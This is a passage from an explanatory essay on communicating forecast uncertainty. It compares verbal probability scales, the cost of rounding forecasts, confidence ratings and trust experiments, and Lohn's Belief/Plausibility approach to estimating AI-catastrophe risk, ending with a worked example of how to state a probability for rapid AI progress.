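| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
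| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |

The same probability can get different labels. A 42% chance is "unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale. The British scale has gaps between its terms, including one at exactly 50%. The IPCC's terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

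Words can also hide a large change in probability. In the earlier worked example, the evidence from 2026 raised the probability of rapid AI progress from 14% to 30%. Both figures are "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so a reader who saw only the word wouldn't know that the probability had changed.

Without a scale, even the people who choose a word may disagree about what it means. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, his board agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When Kent later asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

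Published definitions help only readers who know and apply them. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the percentages beside the words reduced the problem. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that readers may also interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the outcome seems, a particular concern for scenarios about catastrophe.

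British intelligence analysts use words because most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, and numbers could make those judgements look too precise. In *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami (2018) describes similar worries among Canadian analysts, who also feared that managers would use numbers to score their performance. Readers have a reason to ask for numbers because numbers make such scoring possible, though the prospect of being scored may be a good reason for analysts to prefer words.

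### What rounding costs

Critics of numerical estimates doubt that anyone can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and calculated how much worse its Brier score became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

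The table shows the average increase in the Brier penalty. Seven categories match the current American scale, three match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two match phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
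| Trained people working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

For most people, a seven-word scale loses very little if the reader knows what the words mean. The figures for superforecasters are huge partly because their original penalties were so small. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the middle of the lower of two categories, raises the penalty to 0.0625, about 156 times as high.

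Rounding adds a smaller penalty near the middle of the scale. For a well-calibrated 30% forecast, the expected penalty is 0.21. Replacing 30% with 32.5%, the midpoint of the American "unlikely", adds only 0.0006. Replacing it with 16.5%, the midpoint of the IPCC's "unlikely", adds 0.018, or about 9%.

Friedman and colleagues estimated how many probability categories each person could use before finer distinctions stopped improving their forecasts. The average superforecaster managed about 11, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The forecasts were for an average of only 76 days ahead, so these results can't establish how much detail is meaningful in a forecast for 2045. But people would probably not be more precise over twenty years than over eleven weeks.

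It therefore seems reasonable to round most scenario probabilities to the nearest five points. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* goes to the opposite extreme by reporting hundredths of a point, even though its author attributes most of the increase since the previous estimate to a change of method. If choosing another method can move the answer by several points, the hundredths mean nothing. Analysts should still keep the extra digits until the end of a calculation, and they shouldn't round very small probabilities this way, because 0.1% and 2% would both become zero.

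Numerical probabilities can change decisions as well as scores. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the least accurate. This is a reason to train the people who produce the numbers, but it doesn't justify withholding numbers from readers.

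### Rating the evidence separately

A percentage alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so the IPCC rates confidence as well as likelihood. Its authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They combine these judgements into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a confidence level isn't a probability, and that authors mustn't use "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know.

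In IPCC reports, a likelihood given without a confidence level implies high or very high confidence. By that convention, giving rapid AI progress a 30% probability without a confidence level would be misleading, because the evidence about robots is limited and experts disagree.

British intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, how to reduce that uncertainty. American analysts may also give a confidence level, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood, because readers confuse the two.

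They have confused probability with confidence anyway. In a paper written around 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) reported that American agencies disagreed about how to choose a confidence level and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default. The choice is difficult partly because probability and confidence are not fully independent. The paper describes an analyst who says that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement. This makes little sense, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

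The IPCC's system has had similar problems. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear. For an AI scenario, stating what evidence is missing is probably more useful than the word "moderate". For example, "We have good data on software and very little on robots" shows readers where the estimate is weak and what news to look out for.

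### Do ranges and caveats reduce trust?

Some analysts may leave out a range because they fear readers will trust them less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

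On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence lowered that trust by 0.12 points.

A second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared current daily deaths with a projection for the following week. The range didn't significantly reduce trust in either number or in the source. The vague sentence again reduced trust in the numbers, though not in the source. People considered the projection more uncertain than the current figure but didn't trust it less.

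*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including a test on the BBC News website. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the best results came from labelling a figure as an estimate and giving its range.

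These results are encouraging, but they may not apply fully to AI scenarios. A projection of next week's deaths is based on far more data than a probability for 2030. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, and honest ranges for AI are often wide. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which giving a range for future Covid deaths reduced trust in scientists. In any case, readers should rely less on a number that is very uncertain.

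The analyst also has to explain what a range means. "20% to 45%" could be the spread of several experts' answers, the results of one calculation under different assumptions, or one person's view that every probability in the range is equally credible. That person should still bet as if the probability were 32.5%, but the range shows how much the estimate might change with more information.

### Does "this is not a forecast" help?

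Kerr and colleagues didn't test the label "starting point for discussion". Unlike the caveats they studied, it describes what the speaker is claiming and doesn't suggest how far the number might be wrong. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that when a strategist says on television that there is a 50/50 chance of AI destroying humanity, the average viewer will take the figure as a probability estimate. That is plausible, but the article offers no experiment to support it.

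Labeling scenario probabilities as starting points for discussion may not stop readers from anchoring on them, since even a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's estimates. The label might change what readers say about a probability without changing how much it influences them.

A simple experiment could test whether labelling a probability as a starting point for discussion, not a forecast, changes how people use it. Researchers would describe the same scenario to everyone, but give half of the participants a probability of 20% and the other half 60%. Half of each group would also read the label. Everyone would then give their own estimate and say how much they would spend on a precaution. If the label works, the gap between the answers of the 20% and 60% groups should be much smaller among people who read it. Without such results, analysts shouldn't rely on the label to prevent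 misuse.

### Belief, probability and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance, which a single number hides. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of such a catastrophe.)

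Lohn's example is the half-seen die described earlier, with one star, two blank sides and three unseen ones. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How strong is the evidence for a star? You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief is 1/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might say 1/3.
- How far is a star still possible? Only two sides are definitely blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6.

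Lohn records the state of the evidence as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C, Plausibility equals C + I, and probability is C/(C + N).

The same probability can come from very different evidence. In the 2023 project on AI risk, the worried group started with a median probability of 25%. Lohn shows two ways to get that number:

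| Certainty for, certainty against, ignorance | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Someone in the first row knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while someone in the second knows almost nothing and can't rule one out. A government might respond to the first by preparing for a known risk, and to the second by paying for research.

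The two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. This would be true if the sceptics' 0.1% came from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Nobody asked them the extra question that would show whether it is.

The weak point is the formula for probability, which leaves out the ignorance. Using it amounts to assuming that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. If we split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the second row gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 0.50, while the first row stays at 0.25. An even split isn't obviously right either, because with three scenarios it would give each one a third.

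The formula is also unstable when ignorance is high. Raising C from 0.001 to 0.003 in the second row doubles the probability to 0.5, although the expert still knows almost nothing. If an expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75], the formula gives a probability of 100%. Lohn suggests that people with this view may say "probability" when they mean Belief.

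### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, with no ignorance. Expert B's figures are 20% and 80%. Their evidence is [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. If they have independent evidence, we can multiply each of A's numbers by each of B's:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
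- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two results by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into about 4%, which is lower than either estimate. Lohn explains that both experts have independent evidence against a catastrophe, so together they have a stronger case. But this treats 50% as the starting point. If the probability was 5% before either expert looked at the evidence, then both found reasons to raise it, and ordinary probability theory would put the combined answer at about 46%.

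The result also depends on what the experts meant by the remaining probability. If A's remaining 85% and B's remaining 80% represent ignorance, their evidence is [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Either rule then gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. An analyst who has only the original 15% and 20% can't tell which calculation to use.

Dempster's rule can give absurd answers when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to slow AI progress and 1% to moderate progress, while another assigns 99% to rapid progress and 1% to moderate progress. Moderate progress is the only scenario both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule instead assigns almost all the weight to ignorance about which scenario will occur, which is more sensible but doesn't help a planner much.

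Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxes and that no rule is always best. Both rules require independent evidence, so he recommends a form of logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same material. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to estimate as probability, and that experts have less practice with them. Nobody knows which approach is more accurate. His main aim is to describe and communicate risk better.

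Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. These questions are more useful than the formulas. The answers can show whether two people disagree about the evidence or about what to assume when there is little of it. But they don't replace the probability. If a precaution is worthwhile above a 10% risk, a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32% don't settle whether to take it.

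### A poor statement and a better one

Here is a poor way to report the result of the earlier worked example:

> Experts give rapid AI progress a 29.6% chance, but this is not a forecast and there is considerable uncertainty.

The decimal place is meaningless. An analyst produced the number by adjusting survey results, so it isn't the experts' own estimate. The statement has no date and doesn't define rapid progress. Its vague caveat doesn't tell readers how uncertain the number is, and caveats of this kind lowered trust in Kerr and colleagues' experiments.

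The sentence that contains the number should also include the event, the deadline and the date of the estimate, so that people who quote it don't lose them. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest giving the chance that the event won't happen, because readers react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. American intelligence analysts have to explain any change from an earlier judgement and, where appropriate, name developments that would alter it. With the invented judgements from the example, a team could write:

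> As of 5 December 2026, we think there is about a 30% chance that AI progress will be rapid by the end of 2030, and a 70% chance that it will be slower. "Rapid" means a panel of experts would most often choose the rapid scenario from the 2026 survey of economists, in which AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. We started from the economists' average of 14%, which they gave between October 2025 and February 2026. We raised it mainly because AI systems can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Our five team members' estimates ranged from 20% to 45%, mostly because we disagree about how soon robots will catch up, which we have little evidence on. We would raise our estimate to about 50% if a household robot on public sale could reliably do at least four of five common chores by the end of 2027. We would lower it to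 about 15% if none had come close by the end of 2029. We have no track record on questions like this, so we would like to know which step you disagree with.
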